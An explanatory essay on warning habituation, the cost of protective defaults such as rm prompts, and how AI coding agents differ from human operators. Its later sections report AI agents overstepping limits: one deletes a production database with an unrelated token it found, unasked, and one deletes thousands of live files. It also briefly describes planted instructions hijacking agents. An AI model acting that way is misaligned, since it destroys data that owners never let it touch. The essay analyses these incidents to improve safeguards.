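Habituation, the fading of attention to something familiar, can start almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that visual processing dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer warning.

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) measured how often people miss a change in a dialog box they have answered repeatedly. They paid online workers 50 cents to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. At first the only answer was Yes, and one line in the box counted the dialogs answered so far. Then that line changed to an instruction to press No and finish early. Among workers who saw an ordinary dialog, 14 percent pressed No the first time the instruction appeared. About 60 percent never pressed it, even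 though the instruction later switched to capital letters.

The experiment trained the 872 people who finished it to ignore the line that later mattered, so it shows an extreme case. It also had no group that saw the dialog only a few times, so it is hard to know how much of the failure came from repetition. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a follow-up that compared four levels of exposure. Showing the dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed the change immediately to about a third.

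Vance and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment, in which 102 students spent three weeks installing and ranking phone apps from what they took to be an independent app store. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that could, for example, delete their photos or charge their credit card, and had warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. The students refused 87 percent of these apps at the start, but by the end those who always saw the same style of warning refused only 55 percent.

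The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation doesn't require frequent prompts. The dangers weren't rare either, since more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. Learning that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule can't fully explain the students' behavior, because a second group, whose warnings kept changing color, layout or animation, had the same chance to learn this and still refused 76 percent at the end. The students also heeded warnings more after a day without any, which is some evidence that prompts should be rare.

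### One dangerous command among routine ones

These experiments used pop-up windows and phone apps, but in August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published a study of prompts about commands. Its program Claude Code lets Claude write software and run commands on the user's computer. By default, the program had asked the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic had already complained in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

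Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the experiment. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

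Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) blocked the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check, a model that judges each command before it runs, which blocked 937 (89 percent). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and let through only 6 that testers had blocked.

As Willison pointed out, the check would still have missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Adding human review would have helped little, since the figures imply that testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that got past the check. Using both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, though, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

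Testers also blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation probably explains some of this decline. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, which would also explain part of it.

Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have blocked about 180 commands instead of 143 and still approved more than 800. Perhaps many of them had already formed the habit of approving over years of other prompts. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have seen the danger and not cared.

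The testers had little reason to care, because none of their own files or customers were at stake. A programmer whose own work was on the machine might have read the prompts more closely. Schechter and colleagues found such a difference in a 2007 experiment, which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite. Two thirds of the people playing a role in a banking task ignored every sign that the site was unsafe, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. If real stakes halved the failures here too, people would still approve more than 40 percent of the dangerous commands.

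The testers were also approving an agent's commands rather than their own. When `rm -i` prompts about a file, the operator has just typed its name and can compare the prompt with what they meant to type. The testers had to work out what the command would do and whether the task needed it. That is harder, so the 13.6 percent may understate how often people catch their own slips. But people have usually already decided to run a command they typed themselves, which may make them less likely to reconsider it.

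Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the article announcing that the automated check would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. That is a reason to want an independent test, particularly one with independently chosen dangerous commands, because the size of the gap depends on how easily the people and the automated check could each recognize them. It is less reason to doubt that people miss a lot, because university researchers had repeatedly found this with other kinds of warning.

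### What a 97 percent approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve them by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone is almost no evidence of how carefully people review prompts. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of prompts, and a reviewer who never read any would approve 100 percent. The useful figure is the share of dangerous commands that people approve, and the experiment is much better evidence of that.

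Claude Code can also show users a plan for a whole task before starting work, and they reject 39 percent of these plans. Users, many of them the same people, therefore make real decisions about plans but agree almost automatically to another kind of prompt in the same product.

This may be because plans come up less often than commands and are written in ordinary language, whereas a shell command may be hard to read even for a programmer. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a revision. Few people care whether Claude lists a directory. The 39 percent therefore shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

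The prompts that people still see are also not a random sample. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have turned permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. If users have silenced the prompts they found pointless, a larger share of the remaining ones should be worth reading, which makes the 97 percent figure look worse. But the users who were most annoyed by prompts may no longer be counted in that figure.

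Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for serious damage that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database. It found such damage in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions in which people approved commands by hand, and in 2.4 percent of those that used the automated check. Users had chosen between the two modes themselves, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. Still, serious accidents did happen in sessions where a person approved the commands.

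### How HTTPie lost its stars

In early 2022 the creator of HTTPie, a command-line tool for sending requests to websites, clicked to confirm an action that erased the following the project had built on GitHub over ten years. The project lost about 54,000 stars, which people use to mark projects they like, along with everyone who was "watching" it for news. HTTPie's *How we lost 54k GitHub stars* describes the accident.

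The creator wanted to hide an empty profile page. GitHub keeps such a page in a repository, its name for a project's folder of files, and making that repository private hides the page. The creator had just done this for a personal profile, where the repository has the same name as the user. An organization's profile repository is named differently. Without realizing this, the creator made `httpie/cli`, which held the tool itself, private instead of `httpie/.github`.

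GitHub deletes all of a repository's stars and watchers when it becomes private. HTTPie's creator knew this before seeing the confirmation box, which read, "You will permanently lose all stars and watchers of this repository." But the creator thought the repository on the screen was empty and had no stars to lose, so the warning wasn't surprising. According to HTTPie, the box looked exactly the same for an empty repository as for one with 55,000 stars and watchers.

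This was a mistake rather than a slip, because the creator pressed the intended buttons on what they believed was a different repository. The software could have helped prevent it, since GitHub had the star count. HTTPie compares GitHub's confirmation box to a warning that if there are any people in the house you are about to demolish, they will die. A better warning would give the number of people inside. HTTPie also says a dialog should not warn people about actions that have no side effects, so that they don't use up their attention on harmless cases.

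The creator is sure that seeing the number would have made them pause. People are not very reliable judges of what would have stopped them, but the claim is plausible here because 55,000 is so far from zero. Unlike the general warning, the number would have directly contradicted the creator's false belief.

GitHub took half an hour to delete HTTPie's stars and offered no way to stop the deletion. It then declined to restore them, although it had once restored its own desktop project after the same accident. It did change the dialog soon after HTTPie's article appeared.

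### Questions that take some thought

The closest thing to a measurement of accidents prevented comes from hospitals. A doctor who orders a drug in the wrong patient's electronic record makes much the same mistake as an operator who deletes a database from the wrong server, since both give a correct instruction for the wrong target.

*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that randomly divided 4,028 doctors and other staff who place orders into three groups. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened. The third got no prompt.

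The researchers counted an error when someone cancelled an order within ten minutes and placed it for a different patient within the next ten. Interviews had shown that about three quarters of such cases were real wrong-patient orders. Over about six months and 901,776 ordering sessions, the single click reduced these errors by 16 percent and re-entering the details by about 40 percent.

So an ordinary prompt prevented roughly one error in six, even though staff had months to get used to it. The effect is modest, but it contradicts the claim that a frequent prompt prevents nothing. The trial can't show how either prompt affected errors that nobody noticed, which may be the most dangerous ones.

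The single-click prompt was specific enough to name the patient, yet it prevented far fewer errors than re-entry. A name on the screen is easy to skim past if it is almost always the right one. Re-entry may have worked better because it can check whether the open record belongs to the patient the doctor has in mind. If a doctor has the wrong record open and types the intended patient's initials from memory, the initials will not match and the screen will stay locked. A doctor who copies the initials from the screen gets less protection.

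The interface designer Aza Raskin, Jef Raskin's son, doubted that typing a confirmation helps. In "Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo," published in *A List Apart*, he argued that an unusual task, such as typing a game character's name before deleting it, makes people concentrate on the task and not on whether they want to lose the character. He proposed dropping the warning and letting people undo the deletion.

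Another experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggests that Raskin was partly right. Participants thought they were reviewing online games. One game seemed to need a Microsoft plug-in, but for some people the installation dialog named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary dialog, 61 percent installed the suspicious plug-in and 63 percent installed the genuine one, so the odd spelling made almost no difference. When people had to retype the publisher's name first, 32 percent installed the suspicious plug-in and 60 percent installed the genuine one.

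Retyping therefore stopped many bad installations and hardly any good ones. But 31 people typed the fake publisher name and installed the plug-in anyway, and 23 of them had read the name closely enough to pick it out of a list later. With the ordinary dialog, 44 of the 53 people who installed the suspicious plug-in could not identify its publisher afterward. Typing can get people to read a prompt, but it can't ensure that they draw the right conclusion from it. In pilot tests, people who typed the name and installed the plug-in anyway often said that their antivirus software would protect them.

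Requiring people to type also remained effective after repetition. In the five-minute habituation experiment, 73 percent of those who had to retype the important line noticed immediately when it changed, compared with 14 percent of those who saw the ordinary dialog. When people instead had to wait five seconds while a moving highlight led to the line, 59 percent noticed immediately. Static black-on-yellow highlighting had worked well on people seeing it for the first time, but the benefit apparently wore off with repetition, after which only 15 percent noticed the change.

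But a demanding question also discourages harmless actions. In a smaller experiment, a dialog asked people to grant a game extra permissions. For a harmless request, 47 of 82 people agreed when shown an ordinary dialog, but only 7 of 30 agreed when they had to retype the request. Few people would put up with this for every `rm`, so a tool has to save such questions for rare and serious cases.

Displaying information can also help prevent mistakes without asking the user to confirm anything. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied a Boston emergency department that had begun to show patients' photographs at the top of their records. Staff placed 133 apparent wrong-patient orders per 100,000 when the record had a photograph and 186 when it did not. The study was not randomized, and the sickest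 patients were less likely to have a photograph, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for urgency and other factors. The nearest equivalent at a terminal is to show the server's name in the shell prompt, perhaps in red for production.

GNU's `rm -I` has a somewhat better prompt than `rm -i` because it appears less often and gives the number of things named in the command. Someone who types `rm -rI thesis *` instead of `rm -rI thesis*` might see a count of 41 where they expected 3. But someone who runs `rm -rI build` in the wrong directory sees only "remove 1 argument recursively?", which is what they expect, and presses y. A prompt that gave the full path and the number of files inside would have a better chance of surprising them. For the database on the wrong server, the tool could ask the operator to type the server's name without displaying it. An operator who typed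 `test` would then discover the mistake before deleting the database.

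## When is a protective default worth its cost?

A protective default is worthwhile if the losses it prevents outweigh the time it takes from everyone who uses the tool. By that standard, asking about every deletion is usually a waste of time, even if nobody ignores the question. A tool that asks only about a few suspicious deletions can prevent enough loss to justify the interruptions, even if people ignore most of them.

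### A test in seconds

The comparison needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that a given command is an error
- c, the share of errors that the protection catches
- L, the loss from an error
- f, the friction per command, averaged over all commands, including those that never trigger the protection

A protective default is worthwhile when p × c × L is greater than f. If L and f are in seconds, p × c × L is the time the default saves per command, and f is the time spent on it.

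Nobody seems to have measured how often `rm` deletions are mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose one deletion in 5,000 is a mistake, each mistake wastes two hours of work (7,200 seconds), and answering a prompt takes 3 seconds. Without a prompt, mistakes waste an average of 7,200 ÷ 5,000 = 1.44 seconds per deletion. A prompt that prevented every mistake would save those 1.44 seconds but take 3, so it would waste more time than the mistakes do.

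Now suppose the tool prompts for confirmation on only one deletion in 50, perhaps those that name many files or a whole directory, and that those prompts cover 80 percent of the errors. The average delay falls to 3 ÷ 50 = 0.06 seconds per deletion. If operators caught every error they were prompted about, they would save 0.8 × 1.44 = 1.15 seconds per deletion, about 19 times the delay. The selective prompt saves more time per prompt than prompting on every deletion because one in 125 of the deletions it covers is an error, compared with one in 5,000 overall.

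Real operators catch far fewer mistakes. In the hospital trial, a one-click confirmation prevented about 16 percent of wrong-patient orders. Anthropic's testers blocked about 5 percent of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. The table applies those rates to both prompts.

| Share of errors caught when the tool asks | Seconds saved by asking every time (cost: 3) | Seconds saved by asking once in 50 (cost: 0.06) |
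|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| 16% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.058 |

At 16 percent, asking every time costs 13 times what it saves, but the selective prompt saves three times what it costs. At 5 percent, even the selective prompt costs slightly more than it saves.

Other assumptions would change these results. If operators catch 16 percent of errors, a prompt on every deletion saves more time than it takes once an error wastes more than 26 hours, which is plausible on some servers. The error rate could also be higher. In the Boston emergency department, apparent wrong-patient orders on records without a photograph were about nine times as common as the errors assumed here. At that rate of mistaken deletions, a prompt on every deletion would save time overall if it caught 22 percent of the errors.

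GNU `rm`'s refusal to delete `/` is easily justified. It causes no noticeable inconvenience unless a command names `/`, so only those commands matter. Suppose an operator who means it needs a minute to find and type the override, and accidentally wiping a system wastes an eight-hour day, or 480 minutes. If the refusal stops every such accident, it saves time overall as long as more than one in 480 of these commands is an error. If it stopped only a tenth of the accidents, the threshold would be one in 48. Hardly anyone wants to delete `/`, so presumably nearly all of these commands are errors.

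### Herley's case for ignoring advice

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had applied much the same test to computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that people who ignore security advice are often being rational, because following it takes everyone some effort every day, while only a few people would otherwise become victims. Security experts tended to approve of any advice that reduced risk at all. Herley wanted them to show that the reduction in risk, multiplied by the harm, was greater than the effort.

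Few kinds of security advice save users more time than they take. If an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, even advice that prevents every attack must take each user less than 0.98 seconds a day to be worthwhile. For phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords, Herley estimated that 0.37 percent of users fall victim each year. At ten hours per victim, the average user loses 2.2 minutes a year to phishing. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long.

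The saying attributed to Gwyn leaves out this calculation. A small annoyance for everyone can add up to more harm than a disaster for a few. Herley wanted the burden of protection to be in proportion to the number of victims, and thought that educating the people most at risk would do far better than giving advice to everyone. The selective prompt applies the same idea to commands.

Herley's example of browser certificate warnings carries over less well to `rm`. Browsers warn users when they cannot verify a website's certificate, which is meant to prove the site's identity. Herley knew of no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm. But he also observed that attackers preferred to use no certificate rather than risk triggering the warning, so it may have prevented one kind of attack without anyone seeing it work. Attackers adapt to safeguards, but typing errors such as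 stray spaces do not, so counting the errors caught is a fairer test of a safeguard in `rm` than of one in a browser.

Herley (2016), in *More is Not the Answer*, calls users' judgment of costs and benefits "the final court of appeal" where nobody can force them to comply. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested how good that judgment is. They gave 150 online workers a simulated bank account holding up to $5 in real money, and told them how likely they were to be "hacked" and lose it. The workers could reduce the risk by entering a code from their phone at each login. For some, the code cut the chance of a hack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which was worth 2.5 cents on a full account. For others, it cut the chance from 50 percent to 5 percent, worth $2.25.

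Slightly more than half chose the option that was worth more to them after counting their time. This only weakly supports Herley, because coin tosses would also have been right about half the time. Those facing a medium risk did better, with 58 percent choosing well in the first round and 69 percent in the second. The best predictor of a person's choice was their previous choice. So if many people turn a prompt off, that is some evidence that it isn't worth the trouble, but they may also be sticking with a decision they made on a bad day years ago.

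### What the averages leave out

The test depends on the value chosen for L, and the operator and the owner may disagree about that value. Herley pointed out that banks absorbed almost all losses from online fraud, so advice that prevented fraud saved their customers very little. Suppose an operator bears only a tenth of the loss when a file disappears. At a 16 percent catch rate, the selective prompt saves that operator about 0.02 seconds per deletion but takes up 0.06, so the operator has good reason to turn it off, even though it saves the owner 0.17. The test should count the whole loss, but operators will act on their own share of it. A company whose staff handle customers' data therefore has a reason to set the default itself and restrict who can change it.

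An average can also obscure a rare catastrophe. The average loss per error would still be two hours if 999 in every 1,000 errors wasted ten minutes each and the other wasted 1,833 hours, nearly a year's work. At one error in 5,000 deletions, the catastrophe would happen once in five million deletions. Nearly everyone would go a career without one and conclude that an error wastes ten minutes. Under the test, that lost year also counts as no worse than 11,000 losses of ten minutes each, although a small company might survive the ten-minute losses but not the lost year. People buy insurance for this reason, even though on average they pay more than they get back.

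Herley warned against judging advice by its worst case. By his figures, the harm to a phishing victim is about 270 times the average harm per user, and he thought users cared about the average. Using the average is reasonable when a bank refunds the victim, but less so when nobody can replace what was lost. In 2016 he added that the same operating systems are used for nuclear centrifuges and casual web browsing, so it is hard to design one mechanism that suits both. For command-line tools, this means judging protective defaults separately for different commands and machines. `rm` might reasonably require confirmation before deleting a production server's data but not before deleting scratch files.

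The catch rate changes too, because prompts compete for the user's attention. Böhme and Grossklags argue in *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) that each false alarm or unnecessary prompt harms every other program that needs that attention. They discuss a Pigovian tax on prompts, which, like a pollution tax, would charge whoever causes the harm. If needless prompts from other programs cut the catch rate from 17 percent to 5, the drop that Anthropic's testers showed over a session, the selective prompt would save 0.14 seconds less per deletion and no longer be worth having, even though its designer had done nothing wrong. A programmer who adds a prompt should therefore count the errors it will make people miss elsewhere, though nobody has a good way to measure them.

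Quick recovery changes the answer most. Suppose `rm` kept deleted files for a while and restoring one took 30 seconds. Recovering from errors would then take an average of 0.006 seconds per deletion, and even the selective prompt would take ten times as long as that. Users would have to become 240 times as error-prone before they lost as much time as they did without recovery. The prompt would belong on the command that erases the stored files for good, because L goes back up to two hours there.

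These figures leave out a risk Phil Agre described, that people who get used to recovery become careless with commands that don't offer it. They also assume that the operator notices the loss before the stored copy disappears. Still, recovery fits Herley's advice to ask for users' time only as a last resort. It takes disk space and some work from programmers, whereas a prompt takes a few seconds from every user for as long as the tool exists. People who supervise AI agents also seem to care about recovery. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that, when they decided what to permit, it mattered to them whether they could undo the action.

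### Asymmetric paternalism

A default can pass the test and still be unfair, because the people it burdens may not be the ones it helps. Suppose one user in ten makes an error every 500 deletions and the other nine never make any, so the average is still one in 5,000. A perfect prompt on every deletion would save each careless user a net 11.4 seconds per deletion and take 3 seconds from each careful user. If an error wasted ten hours instead of two, the prompt would save time overall, but nine users in ten would still lose 3 seconds per deletion and gain nothing.

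*Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) argues for "asymmetric paternalism", meaning rules that greatly help people who make errors and burden everyone else little or not at all. The paper is about law and economics, but the idea suits software defaults well. A prompt on every deletion does badly by this standard. The selective prompt would take careful users 0.06 seconds per deletion, and the refusal to delete `/` would affect them only if they wanted to delete it.

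The standard is helpful because a tool usually can't tell careful users from careless ones, and it doesn't need to if the protection hardly bothers the careful ones. The division into two groups is too neat, though. If Norman is right that experts are prone to slips, most people are careful on some days and careless on others, so the 3 seconds they spend are mostly for their own protection rather than other people's.

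### Autonomy and the override

Some people would object to protective defaults even if they did more good than harm. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes an argument that paternalism violates people's right of autonomy whether or not its consequences are bad. On this view, an adult who types a command is entitled to have the tool carry it out, regardless of how much time that saves.

Defenders of protective defaults usually reply that users can still override them, as with `--no-preserve-root` for `rm`. That answers the complaint that the tool forbids something, as long as the override is easy to find and works in scripts.

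It doesn't fully answer the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who worry about nudges, which steer people's choices while leaving every option open. They argue that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, 2015). They also contrast a driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it with someone who brushes their teeth because of a subliminal message (quoted in Collins, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). They argue that the driver has at least made a choice.

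Hidden protection is harder to defend than a confirmation prompt, which visibly interrupts users and gives them a chance to think. If `rm` silently moved files to a trash folder, someone who deleted a confidential letter would believe it was gone while other people might still be able to read it. A tool that keeps deleted files should therefore notify the user and offer a way to erase them permanently.

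The autonomy objection is also weaker for slips than it first appears. Arneson describes soft paternalism as the doctrine that paternalism is justifiable only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. The operator who typed the stray space chose to delete only `/tmp/junk`, so a refusal protects that choice. Mistakes are less clear, because someone who deletes `orders` from the wrong server did choose to delete it, but on a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes soft paternalism as allowing interference when needed to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows what they are doing. One well-written prompt does roughly that. Asking again after a clear yes would go further than soft paternalism allows.

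According to Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, the philosopher Sarah Conly thinks even coercive paternalism is fine if it does more good than harm. For a command-line tool, coercion would mean removing the override. That would seldom do more good than harm, because a refusal with an override already stops most of the accidents. Removing the override would have saved the MSI laptop, but it would also have blocked everyone with a good reason to erase a system.

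Both sides of this argument mostly assume that operators are risking their own files. When the files belong to someone else, a safeguard isn't paternalistic, because it protects the owner from the operator. Administrators may have a right to make their own mistakes, but that right doesn't extend to deleting a customer's orders. The owner therefore has the better claim to decide whether there should be an override and who may use it.

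## How does an AI agent differ from the user Unix trusted?

Nearly everything an AI agent deletes belongs to someone else. Unix's trusting defaults rested on the assumption that the user owned what might be lost, knew what the command was for, learned from accidents and worked at human speed. Scripts broke some of these assumptions decades ago, and agents break all four to some degree. Agents also compose their commands as they go, so often nobody has read a command before it runs.

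### Four assumptions about the operator

The early Bell Labs programmers mostly deleted their own files. A person at a terminal today may be deleting an employer's or a customer's files, but still has a job and a reputation to lose, as does a programmer whose script deletes them. An AI agent has no stake in the outcome, and the company that trained it rarely owns the files that are lost.

A person also knows what they meant, even if they typed something else. The argument for deferring to the operator, in the saying attributed to Gwyn, depends on this. A script carries out a purpose that its author chose in advance, which may not suit the machine it runs on. An agent has to infer the purpose from a request, and Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that its interpretation of a task "can drift". A tool that defers to an agent is therefore relying on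 the agent's guess about what the person meant.

The comparison is less one-sided when it comes to learning from mistakes. Someone who has typed `rm * .foo` once will probably check more carefully the next time they type an asterisk. A script's author can fix it, and the fix works every time. The model behind an agent does not normally change when a command goes wrong, and a new session starts without any record of the accident unless someone has saved a note for it. But a company that collects reports of accidents can use them to improve the product for every customer. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior and has used real cases to test its automated check.

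The assumption about speed failed first, because a loop in a script can delete thousands of files before anyone notices. An agent is slower than a script, since a model has to generate each command, but it doesn't wait for a person before starting the next one. Railway, the hosting company where Abdelwahab works, wrote in its *Changelog #0288* (2026), "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." This overstates people's caution. Matthew Wiener did not hesitate before `!r` emptied the wrong directory, and Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands they saw.

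The bigger difference from a script is that an agent may write a new command for each task. A script exists before it runs, so someone can read it, try it on a test machine or check it with ShellCheck, and a script that has worked for five years will probably work tonight.

### All the user's powers

When a person starts a program on a Unix system, the kernel normally gives the running program, called a process, all of that person's powers over files. If Ada runs `rm notes.txt`, the `rm` process could delete every file Ada can delete. It removes only `notes.txt` because its code deletes only the files named in the command. This arrangement is reasonable if programs are predictable and the user chooses which one to run. An agent that Ada starts has the same powers, but how it uses them depends on the text it reads, including text that Ada didn't write.

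Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. A company's Fortran compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite it, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

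A confused deputy is a program that misuses authority it was given for another purpose. The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass the compiler the authority to write to a file together with the file's name, so that a user who couldn't write to the billing file couldn't get the compiler to do it either.

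Agents are unusually easy to trick into acting for someone other than their user. If a stranger plants an instruction in a web page and an agent reads and follows it, the stranger has used the user's permissions without having an account on the machine. The kernel treats the agent's commands as the user's own because the process belongs to the user. A confirmation prompt in `rm` wouldn't help much if the same agent answers it.

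### Four causes

Planted instructions are one of four reasons that Anthropic gives for why an agent might take a dangerous action:

1. The agent is overeager. It understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, perhaps by deleting something that seemed to be in the way.
2. It makes an honest mistake about what a command will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy.
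3. It follows instructions that someone planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output.
4. The model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing the fourth in practice, and tuned its check to the first two, of which it had examples.

In one example adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch in Git is a named line of work. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and remote ones on a server, which they often share with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

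Nothing in the command showed that it was wrong, because the same line would have been correct if the user had meant the remote branches. Git could not have detected the error, and the agent could have done so only by asking. The agent was mistaken if it misread the request, and overeager if it went ahead despite the ambiguity, but it is hard to tell from outside which happened. The distinction makes little difference to the owner of the branches, and Anthropic says the defense is to block the action whatever the cause.

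### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, a coding program, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had been doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when some credentials did not match. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, storage space that PocketOS rented from Railway.

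To do this the agent needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, without realizing that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions, and nine seconds later the database was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so they appeared to be gone too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. When customers arrived to pick up cars the next morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

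The agent was overeager and also made an honest mistake. When Crane demanded an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which Crane calls a confession. That account fits the facts, although a model's later explanation of its own behavior is not reliable evidence of the cause.

The deletion was only partly a case of the confused deputy. The agent used authority that Crane had created for another purpose, as Hardy's compiler did, but nobody had given the agent that authority. Crane and Railway disagree about how avoidable this was. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project and environment, but conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, the easiest choice gave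 the token full access to the account, and a narrower default would have stopped the deletion.

Crane mainly demanded a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete alone, and gave the examples of typing the volume's name and approving by text message or email. An agent can type a name as easily as it can type y, so only approval by text or email would have involved a person. That person might have noticed the word "production", though people often approve things they shouldn't.

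Delaying deletions by default would have mattered most. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume in its dashboard, the website where they manage their accounts, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. A delay would also have worked even if nobody was paying attention when the request arrived.

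Railway had made its interface for people protective by default and its API for programs trusting by default. That is sensible if the programs are scripts that somebody has written and tested. An agent uses the API as a script does, but it decides what to delete as it works, as a person does. The trusting default had already hurt another customer, who asked Railway in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* to recover a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee answered that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

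Railway recovered PocketOS's data from separate backups it keeps for disasters. Its chief executive told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once the two men were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The change protects against scripts and people as well as agents, and requires little more than keeping deleted data on disk for two more days.

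### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer. Antipov (2026) gives the most detailed account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. The developer later deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

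The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old one first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. It also damaged the project's Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine.

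A deletion routine that by default removed a link and left its target alone would have prevented this. `rm -r` does this with symbolic links, the nearest Unix equivalent of junctions. But the agent had written the script itself, so no maintainer had chosen its defaults. Phil Agre's undelete command failed to cover deletions in Emacs for much the same reason. Agents write new programs all the time, so any protection that exists only in `rm` is less valuable than it was.

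A preview might not have helped, because it would have listed the files reached through the junctions under paths that seemed to lie inside the mirror, where the agent was supposed to be deleting. A total of 55,550 would have looked wrong only to someone who knew roughly how big the mirror was.

Protection underneath the script would have worked better. A sandbox that let commands change only the mirror's real location on the disk would have blocked the other deletions, whatever the script did. Antipov points out that Claude Code's sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. Automatic disk snapshots would also have limited the loss.

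A person who ran the same script would have lost the files just as quickly, so the 103 seconds are weak evidence about agents. The agent did report the damage, though only after the script had finished, telling the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. This is a counterexample to Abdelwahab's generalization that agents tend to keep going when they go wrong, while people stop and ask for help.

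### Mistakes more than slips?

An agent can't press the wrong key, which rules out one kind of slip, but its errors can still be hard to classify as slips or mistakes. The PocketOS deletion was a mistake. The junction case is less clear-cut. The agent was right to delete the old mirror, but its plan treated links as ordinary folders, and the script carried out the plan as written.

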